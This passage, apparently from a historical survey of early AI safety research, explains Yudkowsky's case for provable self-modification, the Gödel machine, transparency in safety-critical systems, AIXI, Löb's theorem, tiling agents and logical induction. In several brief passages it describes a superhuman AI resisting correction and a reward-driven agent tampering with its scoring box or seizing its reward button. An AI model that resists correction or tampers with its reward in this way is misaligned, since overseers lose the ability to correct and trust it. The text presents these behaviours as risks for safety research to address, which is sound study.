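The same post gives neural networks considerable praise. Yudkowsky wrote that backpropagation works well on a wide class of real problems and involves deeper mathematics than the Socrates database. He also considered a network easier to analyse in one respect, because more of the cognitive work happens on a chip that researchers can inspect, whereas nobody can see why an operator typed a particular sentence. He was harsher about traditional logic-based AI, which he did not expect to produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the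 moon. He added that thirty years without success proved nothing in particular about networks, so their later success reflects worse on his tone than on his argument. A later section covers his more recent views.

Some readers defended the distinction Yudkowsky was attacking. One replied that it described a real cultural divide, since AI researchers at the time did not learn or use continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in their papers. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with this, because two camps can dominate a field even when other designs are possible.

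He also concluded that people could not postpone work on a theory of safe AI merely because they expected AI to be thirty years away. By his count, seventeen years passed between the perceptron in 1957 and backpropagation in 1974, even though backpropagation looks obvious in hindsight. Commenters answered that the field now had more researchers, better communication and faster computers. One example is weak evidence of how long a different theory would take, but it does show that a simple idea can take a long time to find.

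### Why proof still mattered

Yudkowsky thought little of logic as a design for a mind, but he still wanted mathematical proof. Yudkowsky (2006) explained why in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. No method can determine, for every possible program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they can understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge that will carry at least 30 tons without being able to predict what an arbitrary structure will carry.

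He feared that AI researchers might instead accumulate working algorithms without understanding the combined system, and then wrongly believe that it would be friendly. Early supporters of networks trained by backpropagation hoped that the networks would be intelligent. He compared this hope to alchemy because the supporters expected intelligence without knowing what would cause it.

A common objection was that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any restriction. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily want to. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, for example, because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI could still change its goals by mistake, and he addressed this possibility by returning to the example of computer chips.

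A manufacturer cannot easily repair a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove the design correct beforehand. A person chooses the next intermediate result, a theorem-proving program works out a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier checks every step. The person guides the program through an enormous search, and the verifier makes a proof of ten billion steps as trustworthy as one of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might both guide the search and reliably check the proof when it modified its own code, and so keep its goals stable through many changes.

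The chapter gives no acceptable failure rate, but the arithmetic shows why he wanted such a demanding standard. If each change has a probability p of ruining the system's goals, and the failures are independent, the chance that the goals survive n changes is (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 changes and a risk of 0.1 per cent each, that chance is about 37 per cent. At a risk of one in a million per change, it is 99.9 per cent. Researchers later imagined a billion changes in a row, and a 99 per cent chance of surviving those would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per change.

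Ordinary testing can hardly establish such rates. By the 3/n rule from the first section, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a change has a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the next change would require another three million.

#### Does the independence assumption hold?

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the changes fail independently. The result would be different if the only risk were a shared flaw that had a 0.1 per cent chance of existing and would ruin every change. Each change would still have a 0.1 per cent risk of failure, but the chance that all 1,000 succeed would be 99.9 per cent instead of 37 per cent.

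In an intermediate case, half of all possible systems make changes perfectly, while the other half have a 0.2 per cent risk of failure each time. Someone who doesn't know which kind they have should put the risk of the first change at 0.1 per cent, as before. But the chance of completing 1,000 changes is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.998^1000, or about 57 per cent. Each success is evidence that the system belongs to the safe half, so the estimated risk falls with each one.

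The risk can also fall because each new version is better at checking its successor. If the chances of failure were 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, the total risk would stay below 1.2 per cent however long the series ran. The risk could instead rise if each new version were more complicated and harder to check.

So the risk per change does not always have to be tiny, but a tiny risk is enough to keep the total risk low, even if failures are not independent. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual risks, so 1,000 changes with a one-in-a-million risk each carry a total risk of at most 0.1 per cent.

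If a system formally proves that every change meets the same specification and checks all the proofs with the same verifier, the checking adds almost no separate risk at each step. But a mistake in the specification or verifier could affect every change, so the overall risk is mostly the risk of such a mistake. People can concentrate on reducing that risk before the first change, but they cannot reduce it to zero. The comparison "as trustworthy as a proof of ten steps" also holds only if the verifier and the hardware work.

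The calculation also treats every failure as permanent. If people can notice a bad change and reverse it, a higher failure rate may be acceptable. Yudkowsky thought people could not count on reversing changes once a system was smarter than its programmers, because it might resist correction. His argument for near-perfect reliability therefore depends on a claim about how powerful future AI will be, as well as on the mathematics.

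### The Gödel machine

Yudkowsky did not develop the idea of provably safe self-modification in detail, but referred readers to a related 2003 proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The machine has two parts that share computing time. One is a problem-solver that deals with the outside world and can start as any program, including a neural network that learns by trial and error. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own software, what is known about the environment and a utility function for the machine to maximise.

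The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now gives higher expected utility than continuing to run its current program and proof search.

Suppose the utility is the number of points earned before a deadline. The current problem-solver earns 10 points an hour. A proposed replacement would earn 11, but installing it would stop all work for two hours. With 100 hours left, the replacement would earn 98 × 11 = 1,078 points, against 1,000 for the current program. With 15 hours left, it would earn 143 points against 150, so the machine should not switch. The two options are equal at 22 hours. The full comparison is harder because the proof must also account for the even better replacement the machine might find if it kept searching.

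Logic thus governs changes to the problem-solver, whatever it consists of. The guarantee is about expected utility, given the axioms. If the utility function rewards the wrong outcome, the machine can prove that a change will better achieve that outcome. The proof requirement also does not make a dangerous initial problem-solver safe, because the machine starts running it without any proof.

In practice, nobody also has a set of axioms from which a program could prove that new weights would make a large network better at driving a car in a city. The machine would probably leave the network unchanged. Even with good axioms, it could miss useful changes, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof. The entry *tiling agents* on the forum LessWrong describes another obstacle, Löb's theorem, which limits an agent's ability to prove that its successors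 will reason correctly. The next section covers this obstacle.

### The common view of transparency

A second way to gain confidence in a system is to look inside it. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), by MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, surveyed what engineers had written about this. It set out a common view, partly to question it. On this view, testing a system's outputs provides some confidence, and being able to inspect its workings gives people more ways to establish that it is reliable. The view also holds that many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect, and that logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones.

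Safety engineers had practical reasons for this view. Nusser wrote in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields distrust neural networks, even those that are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will perform well on every possible input. A wrong decision in these fields is often irreversible. Kurd observed in 2005 that a network's behaviour is spread across weights that mean little to an observer. Whitby had written in 1996 that the safety problems of traditional AI were insignificant compared with those of neural networks and programs produced by simulated evolution. People could test such systems on many cases without knowing exactly how they worked.

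Some kinds of machine learning are easier to inspect than others. The survey illustrates this with an example from Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a bank uses a learned program to screen mortgage applications. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it rejected someone. A decision tree is easier to audit because it applies a series of tests, and each result determines the next test or the final decision. If the tree tests income first and then previous addresses, an auditor can follow a rejected application through it and see that the address made the difference. The auditor can then check whether the address is a proxy for something the bank is not allowed to consider, such as race.

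The comparison works best for a small decision tree with meaningful questions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also listed Bayesian networks among the more transparent methods. But Muehlhauser cautioned that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that do not correspond to familiar concepts may be no clearer than a large neural network.

Galliers argued for logic in 1988 on the grounds that anyone can examine a theory written as axioms and that its language has a precise meaning, so people can look for inconsistencies and unintended consequences. Another argument for logic was that some logic-based systems are suitable for formal verification, which chip makers had adopted after a division error in a processor cost Intel $500 million. Engineers had also applied formal verification, at least in part, to flight controls, railway controls and pacemakers.

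### The limits of formal methods

MIRI's survey acknowledges the limits of formal methods, quoting a 1993 paper by Fox, who considered them difficult, slow and perhaps practical only for relatively modest applications. His more basic objection was that a guarantee depends on the designer foreseeing what could go wrong, as the ice on the two sensors illustrated. Fox thought that all real systems are open to unpredictable events to some extent. Corrupted data, user errors and incompatible software versions can also make a correct design fail.

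He added that rigorous testing and fault-tolerant design have the same weakness, since they also require designers to predict the circumstances in which the system will operate. This is a strong objection to treating verification as sufficient, but it gives no reason to replace proof with testing.

Bowen and Hinchey reported in 1995 that successful projects usually applied formal methods only to critical parts. In CICS, a large software project often cited as a major success for formal methods, only about a tenth of the system received formal treatment. They recommended making development as formal as possible, "but not more formal".

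The critical parts of a general-purpose AI are hard to choose because its makers do not know all the situations it will meet. In a follow-up post, MIRI (2014) quoted engineers who thought that testing every state and input of a complex autonomous system was becoming impossible. It also quoted the US Air Force, which wrote in a 2010 report that all but relatively low levels of autonomy could not be certified because suitable verification and validation methods were lacking. People who wanted to use autonomous machines therefore demanded better methods, as did people who worried about them.

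### What happens with 100,000 rules

Muehlhauser ended with three open questions, one of which was whether logic keeps its advantage in larger systems. He wrote that a system with 200 logical rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but that this might not hold with 100,000 of each.

If an inspector needs one minute to read a rule, reading a system of 200 rules takes a little over three hours, and reading a system of 100,000 takes about ten months of full-time work. Both are feasible, but reading rules individually does not reveal how they interact. At one minute per pair, checking the 19,900 pairs of rules in the smaller system would take about eight weeks of full-time work. The larger system has almost five billion pairs, which would take about 9,500 years to check without a break. Checking groups of three or more rules would take even longer.

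Interactions matter because two sensible rules can conflict. Recall the vehicle controller that must hand over to a backup when its sensors disagree. Another engineer might add a rule that the controller must not hand over while the backup is restarting. If the sensors disagree during a restart at noon, the system can derive both Handover(noon) and ¬Handover(noon). In standard logic, it can then derive anything at all:

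1. Handover(noon) is true, so "Handover(noon) or the brakes work" is true.
2. Handover(noon) is also false, so the brakes must work.

The same reasoning proves that the brakes do not work. Every step is valid, and an inspector could have read both rules without noticing the problem. Programs can search for contradictions, but no program can decide for every set of first-order sentences whether the set is consistent.

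Logic still has an important advantage in explaining individual conclusions. A logic-based system can list the premises it used, and if it used only four of its 100,000 rules, an inspector can ignore the rest. A trained network with 100,000 weights normally provides no such list. But the list helps less when a logic-based system fails to act, because there is no derivation to inspect and the cause may be that somebody forgot to write a rule. The common view therefore holds up well for explaining a large rule-based system's individual conclusions, but much less well for predicting its overall behaviour.

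Muehlhauser pointed out that one can at least query a Bayesian network for the probability of X. Participants in an online discussion that he started, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, disagreed about how useful this was. One objected that the network needs a node that means exactly X, and that people must know which node it is. This participant argued that with logical rules, people could at least prove that a term in the system matches X in some model, and then query what follows about it. Another replied that a Bayesian network can also answer queries that no single node represents, such as how likely A is given B. Both kinds of query can be impractical, because calculations in large Bayesian networks are slow and a search for a logical proof may never end if no proof exists.

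### Labels, names and tools

Muehlhauser also asked whether categories such as "logic-based" and "Bayesian" predict transparency, since either kind of system can express the same probabilistic model of the world. There are good reasons to doubt that they do. The sensor network in the first section has seven numbers and is easy to understand, as was the running robot's network of about twenty neurons. Transparency seems to depend heavily on a system's size and on whether its parts correspond to concepts that people already have.

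Names can make such a correspondence look closer than it is. Yudkowsky's 2008 post on neural networks criticised AI programs for using "suggestively named" symbols. The predicate Handover seems clear because an engineer chose an English word for it. If every name in a system of 100,000 rules were replaced with a code such as G0417, the program would derive the same conclusions, but a reader would have little idea what those conclusions were about. An inspector therefore benefits from accurate names and can be misled by wrong ones.

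A participant in the 2013 discussion went further and claimed that access to source code harms a safety review. Comments and variable names suggest what the code is supposed to do, so reviewers may skip tests they would otherwise run. He proposed that two teams build the system separately and test each other's programs without seeing how they work.

Another participant answered with the example of quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. It is fast on almost all random lists, so a thousand random tests may not expose a problem. But someone who knows how it works can construct a list that makes it extremely slow. For a million items, a simple version typically needs tens of millions of comparisons, but in the worst case it needs about 500 billion. A serious tester would not use only random lists, as the first participant objected, but a tester who knows the method can find the bad list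 much more easily. Misleading names are therefore a good reason to add independent tests, but only a weak one for concealing the code.

Muehlhauser also asked how much transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools people use to inspect it. His example was Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear interface. A system may contain the right information without presenting it clearly to its operators. Better displays would not solve the problem of 100,000 interacting rules, but they could help an inspector find the few that matter in a particular case.

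For neural networks, such tools were still primitive. In 2005, Taylor suggested methods for extracting rules from a trained network so that engineers could analyse the rules formally. In 2011, Ng described how to find the input that most strongly activates a particular unit, which gives some idea of what the unit detects. This kind of research grew into the field of interpretability, which a later section covers.

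In its survey, MIRI suggested investing disproportionately both in transparent methods and in making opaque ones easier to inspect. The survey's evidence indicated that relying only on transparent methods could mean giving up capability, since the most capable methods tended to be the most opaque. In the discussion, one reader asked Muehlhauser how sure he was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a friendly AI.

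## Logic as a tool for studying ideal reasoners, 2013 to 2016

From 2013, MIRI's researchers spent most of their time on mathematics, much of it mathematical logic. They did not predict that advanced AI would be a logic-based system, though outsiders could easily conclude that they did. Soon after succeeding Muehlhauser as director, Nate Soares wrote in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that the institute did not distinguish between types of AI software. He wanted a theory that would help programmers whatever design they used.

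MIRI did have some views about which designs people ought to build, though these were not forecasts of what people would build. In its research summary, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, MIRI preferred precisely specified decision algorithms to programs produced by simulated evolution, because people can make such algorithms transparent. Soares also expected that a highly reliable system would need at least some parts built from the ground up for safety.

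### Problems that more computing power would not solve

Soares chose problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. He kept the problems that mathematicians could start on at once, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve anyway, and that people could not safely hand over to a machine. These criteria excluded some important problems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called program verification absolutely crucial for extremely reliable software, but left it out of their agenda because plenty of people were already studying it.

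Soares thought testing was essential but not enough, and he illustrated this with an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. They used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. Testing the search program on a simulated board would not have revealed this possibility unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves.

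His main example was a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Nobody has to define human welfare or worry about what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. Soares claimed that even with these simplifications, nobody knew how to write the program.

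For some other tasks, people did know how to write a program that would work on such a computer. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A program could learn to score well by brute force, using a limited version of AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward from its environment, and chooses each action as follows.

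1. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the environment works.
2. It discards the programs whose output conflicts with what it has observed so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so that simpler hypotheses count for more.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs using these weights.

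Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. The programs predict total rewards of 5, 0 and 0 if the agent goes left, and 3, 6 and 9 if it goes right. The expected reward is (8 × 5) / 11, or about 3.6, for going left and (8 × 3 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 9) / 11, or about 4.1, for going right, so the agent goes right.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments but is itself uncomputable. No computer can run it exactly, partly because no method can determine for every program whether it will ever produce another output. AIXI also stands outside its environment and only exchanges signals with it, whereas a real machine is part of the world it has to model and much smaller than that world.

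The more serious problem for the diamond machine is that AIXI's hypotheses are opaque. The calculation above uses only the rewards that the programs predict, not what happens inside the programs. This is also why the picture box has to be indestructible. If the agent could open the box and make it display the top score forever, that plan would probably have the highest predicted score.

When the goal is to make diamonds, the machine receives no score from outside. It would have to find the carbon atoms in each predicted future and count the ones with the right bonds, but nothing in an arbitrary program is labelled "carbon atom". Even if somebody attached the label, the machine might later learn that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and switch to a model in which the label no longer refers to anything. Soares and Fallenstein called this the problem of ontology identification.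 A supervisor could avoid it by pressing a reward button whenever diamond appears, but then the machine would have an incentive to seize the button.

A commenter on Soares's essay suspected that the problem came partly from assuming unlimited computing power. AIXI has enough computing power to replace all its ideas with a single most detailed model. A machine with limited resources would keep several models and use the atomic one only when the extra precision justified the extra computation. Its designers would still have to link the right arrangement of particles in the detailed model to "carbon atom" in the coarser one. The commenter expected ordinary machine learning research to solve this, since any generally intelligent machine would need such links. That is a good argument that capable systems will have concepts like "carbon atom", but it does not show that their designers will be able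 to find the concept inside the system and attach a goal to it, which is what Soares wanted.

### The analogies with chess and probability

Soares thought that working out a brute-force solution would supply the concepts for a practical program, though he did not expect anyone to run the solution itself. One of his precedents was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess. Poe argued correctly that it was a hoax, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last.

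Claude Shannon showed in 1950 that a chess program can choose a move by listing every possible continuation to the end of the game and then working backwards, which Poe had missed. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black has one reply that loses and another that wins. After the second, every reply leads to a draw. Black would choose the winning reply to the first move, so White should play the second.

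Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched part of the tree of possible games and estimated the rest, because no computer can list them all. Its programmers could not have described what they were approximating without Shannon's idea of that tree. Soares thought that anyone who could not say how to build a machine that makes as much diamond as possible, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, was missing a similar basic idea, as Poe was when he wrote about chess machines before Shannon.

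He drew a second analogy with probability theory. Hardly anyone tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but the theory helps engineers see where many systems will fail. For example, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence. If the starting probability is zero, the result is zero, so no evidence will convince the system of it. An engineer who knows this can look for such zeros before anyone uses the system.

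Both precedents are real, but Soares picked cases in which theory succeeded. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application had often come before theory, and claimed only that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can put lives at risk. Chess is also an unusually easy case, because its rules define winning exactly. The diamond example was meant to show that nobody had an equally exact definition for a goal in the physical world.

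### Why the theorems were about formal logic

Much of this work used formal logic, even though AIXI and probability theory do not require it. Soares and Fallenstein gave an engineering reason. People who need extremely high reliability, such as the makers of autopilot software, often use formal logical systems, and an AI that is about to make a dangerous change to itself may need something similar, even if it mostly thinks in other ways. They called logic "a good starting point" for studying such changes, but wrote that practical agents would eventually have to reason about smarter successors without certainty.

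Defenders of this work also made a humbler argument, comparing the researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is too dark to see anywhere else. Agents that follow fixed rules inside a formal system are unrealistic, but mathematicians can prove theorems about them. The defenders hoped that much of what researchers learned about these agents would still hold after adding randomness and limits on computation. The argument depends on that hope, which has to be checked separately for each result. Löb's theorem is a useful test case because researchers have examined what happens to it under randomness and under limited computation.

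### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic. "T proves P" means that P has a proof using T's axioms and rules. Proofs are strings of symbols, and mathematicians can encode strings as numbers, so T contains sentences about what T itself proves. □P stands for the sentence "T proves P".

Someone who trusts T would like to add that whatever T proves is true, or □P → P for every sentence P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only in the cases where it is no use:

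If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof relies on three facts about T.

(a) If T proves X, then T also proves □X.
(b) T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
(c) T proves □X → □□X.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. A method due to Kurt Gödel produces a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P). In effect, S is the sentence "If T proves this sentence, then P". If T proves □P → P, then T also proves each of the following lines.

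1. S → (□S → P), by the construction of S.
2. □S → □(□S → P), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 by (b).
4. □S → □P, from line 3 by (c).
5. □S → P, from line 4 and the supposition that □P → P.
6. S, from line 5, because S is equivalent to □S → P.
7. □S, from line 6 by (a).
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. Let P be "1 = 2". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that T does not prove 1 = 2, which means that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 1 = 2 and is inconsistent.

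### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explored what this means for self-modifying machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In a simplified version of their problem, an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It could hand over to a successor that runs on faster hardware and follows the same rule. To approve the handover, the agent tries to reason as follows, for any action a.

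1. The successor does a only after finding a proof in T of Safe(a).
2. So if the successor does a, then □Safe(a).
3. If □Safe(a), then Safe(a).
4. So if the successor does a, then a is safe.

The agent can establish the first two lines by reading the successor's code. Line 3 has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only for actions that T can already prove safe. The agent has no general proof that covers actions it has not examined.

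The agent could try to prove in advance that each action is safe, but this would defeat the purpose of the successor, which would not really be smarter if the agent could already work out what it would do in every situation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. The agent instead needs an argument about how the successor reasons, and that argument fails at line 3.

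Adding the missing premise as an axiom makes the problem worse. Let T′ be T plus the axiom "Whatever T′ proves safe is safe". T′ then satisfies the condition of Löb's theorem for every action, so it proves that every action is safe, including driving the vehicle from the first section off a bridge.

An agent that requires a proof of safety for every modification will reject some safe modifications because no proof exists. MIRI's work had started from this strategy, which some critics considered an easy solution. Missing a few unusual improvements would be acceptable, but the agent also has to reject a copy of itself with a faster processor.

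### A descending chain of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a partial repair that uses a series of theories instead of one. The series starts with an ordinary theory T0. T1 is T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 is T1 plus the assumption that whatever T1 proves is true, and so on. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because no theory in the series includes the assumption that everything it proves is true.

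An agent that reasons in T3 can now approve a successor that reasons in T2, because T3 assumes line 3 of the argument above, where □ now means "T2 proves". That successor can approve one that reasons in T1, which can approve one that reasons in T0. The agent that reasons in T0 cannot approve any successor in the chain.

Each handover therefore uses up one level. To allow for the billion changes in the previous section, designers would have to start with the theory numbered one billion. They could write this theory down, since the added assumptions all follow one pattern, but they would have to fix the maximum number of changes in advance. Every successor would also trust a narrower range of proofs than its predecessor, even though it was meant to be an improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered this a serious defect and looked for alternatives, but found none that satisfied them.

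According to MIRI's research summary, researchers implemented a related principle, "if P is provable, then P", in HOL4, a program that helps people write and check formal proofs. They had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets, they could extend the method to systems that replace themselves. As in the descending chain, users rely on a stronger theory to justify a weaker one, and they have to accept the stronger theory's extra assumption without proof.

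### Does the obstacle disappear with probabilities?

The proof of Löb's theorem uses fact (b) to chain implications together without losing certainty. An agent that acts on high probability rather than proof can lose certainty at each step. If it gives 99 per cent to both X → Y and X, the laws of probability guarantee only 98 per cent for Y. So if "□" means "I am at least 99 per cent sure", (b) can fail, and the proof no longer works.

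Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless reported that many of the obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport were more optimistic in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credited Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketched some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

Their first theorem assumes that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. An agent can then achieve as much by acting as a rewritten version of itself would as by actually rewriting itself, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because the agent in the theorem picks all its future actions in one calculation, so there is no later decision-maker for it to trust.

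An agent that decides one action at a time can have good reason to distrust itself. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is green is less than one in three, red has the higher expected payoff, even though it would do best by always choosing green. It would therefore benefit from forcing itself to press green. The theorem for agents of this kind assumes that such situations do not arise, and Demski and colleagues admitted that the result depended too heavily on this assumption. With probabilistic reasoning, the proof that trust is impossible no longer applies, but nobody has yet convincingly explained when trust is justified.

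### Limits on the length of proofs

Real machines can't search through infinitely many proofs, so it matters whether results like Löb's still hold when the search is limited. Andrew Critch studied this question in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His main application was to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

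Soares and Fallenstein describe earlier work by Bárász and colleagues on programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem shows that two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If T proves P, then each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. T can verify this from the source code, so T proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves P, and the programs cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, no such proof exists as long as T is sound, so the program defects and nobody can exploit it.

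This argument assumes that the programs can search for as long as they like. Suppose instead that they consider only proofs of up to k characters. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of cooperation exists, but it might be too long for either program to find. Critch proved a version of the theorem with a length limit. For a statement p(k) about the number k, write □k p(k) for "T proves p(k) in at most k characters". In a slightly simplified form, his result is:

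If T proves □k p(k) → p(k) for all k above some threshold, then T proves p(k) for all k above some (possibly higher) threshold.

The reason, roughly, is that raising the limit, k, makes the required proof only a little longer. The proof has to include k, and a number ten times as large takes one more digit to write. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof needs 10,000 characters plus 100 for each digit of k. If k is 10,000, the proof needs 10,500 characters and does not fit, but if k is 100,000, it needs 10,600 and fits easily. Two programs with a large enough limit therefore still cooperate.

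The obstacle to trust also remains when a successor uses only short proofs. An agent cannot prove in general that such a successor is right for every large length limit k unless it can already prove the successor's conclusions for large k. For any single limit, an agent using T can in principle justify its trust by checking every string that might be a proof, but with 50 symbols and a limit of only 100 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings to check.

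The streetlight defence holds up well here, because the positive results about cooperation and the negative results about trust both apply to agents with finite resources. But the resources required may still be impractically large. Critch's theorem limits the length of a proof rather than the time it takes to find one, and a program that tried every string of up to 10,000 characters would not finish in any practical amount of time.

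### Logical induction

Most of the time, a reasoner has neither a proof nor a disproof of the claim it cares about, and probability theory does not cover this case. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose this digit is a 7. That fact then follows from arithmetic, and so from 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit would put the chance of a 7 at about 10 per cent.

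Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the perfect reasoner with one that works like a stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. The reasoner sets new prices every day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another, and the reasoner has to anticipate the results.

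The traders in this market are programs that choose what to buy and sell each day at the current prices. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to choose the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

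This condition has many consequences. For example, suppose a program can output only one number, and the market prices both "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will pay out at most $1, because the sentences cannot both be true. The profit is at least 20 cents, even if nobody ever runs the program. If the market kept mispricing sentences in this way, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must learn to avoid such mistakes.

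The same reasoning applies to statistical patterns. Suppose the market prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for one large n after another. If a tenth of those digits are sevens and no efficient method predicts which, a trader who sells a share each time makes an average of 5 cents per share, or about $50 after a thousand digits. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents.

A market can also deal with sentences about its own prices, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Traders can profit by buying when the price is clearly below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and by selling when the price is clearly above, because the sentence is then false. Their trades push the price closer and closer to 50 cents, until the remaining differences are too small for them to react to. A reasoner that had to call the sentence either true or false would contradict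 itself.

#### Trust in future beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Roughly, its current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 90 per cent, is at least about 90 per cent.

A trader can enforce this. Let φ be a sentence, let X be "the price of φ on day 200 will be above 90 cents", and let Y be "X and φ". Suppose that X costs 50 cents today and Y costs 30 cents, so the reasoner gives φ a probability of only 60 per cent given X. A trader buys one share of Y for 30 cents and sells 0.9 shares of X for 45 cents, which leaves the trader with 15 cents.

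If X turns out to be false on day 200, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 15 cents. If X is true, the trader owes 90 cents on X but can then sell a share of φ for more than 90 cents. The share of Y now pays exactly when φ does, so it covers whatever the trader may owe on φ, and the trader ends up with more than 15 cents. To stop traders from repeating this forever, the price of Y has to rise to at least about 0.9 × 50, or 45 cents, as self-trust requires.

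Löb's theorem allows this kind of trust because the reasoner asserts only that a sentence is at least about 90 per cent likely if it will later be more than 90 per cent sure of it. It never asserts that everything it comes to believe is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists strong trust in its own reasoning process among a logical inductor's properties. The self-trust result is still far from enough to justify approving a successor, because it covers only the same reasoner's later beliefs. A successor may reason by other methods and will also have goals and take actions.

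#### Why nobody can use it

Unlike AIXI, the method is computable. It goes through the possible traders one after another, gives each a limited budget, combines their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

One reason is the amount of computation needed to find the prices. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists, too many to try one by one. The algorithm also does not decide what is worth thinking about, which any practical reasoner must do.

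The guarantees are also weak, because they describe only what happens eventually. A logical inductor whose prices for the first million days were replaced with random numbers would still meet the definition, because traders could make only a limited profit in that time. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Anyone relying on the system tomorrow would need a bound on how quickly it learns, and the known bounds are poor. Logical induction did answer the sort of question Soares had asked, by showing how to reason well about unproved mathematics given enough computing power. Deep Blue came 47 years after Shannon's paper, so the lack of a practical version by 2016 was not strong evidence against the approach.

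### Why logic, and not something else?

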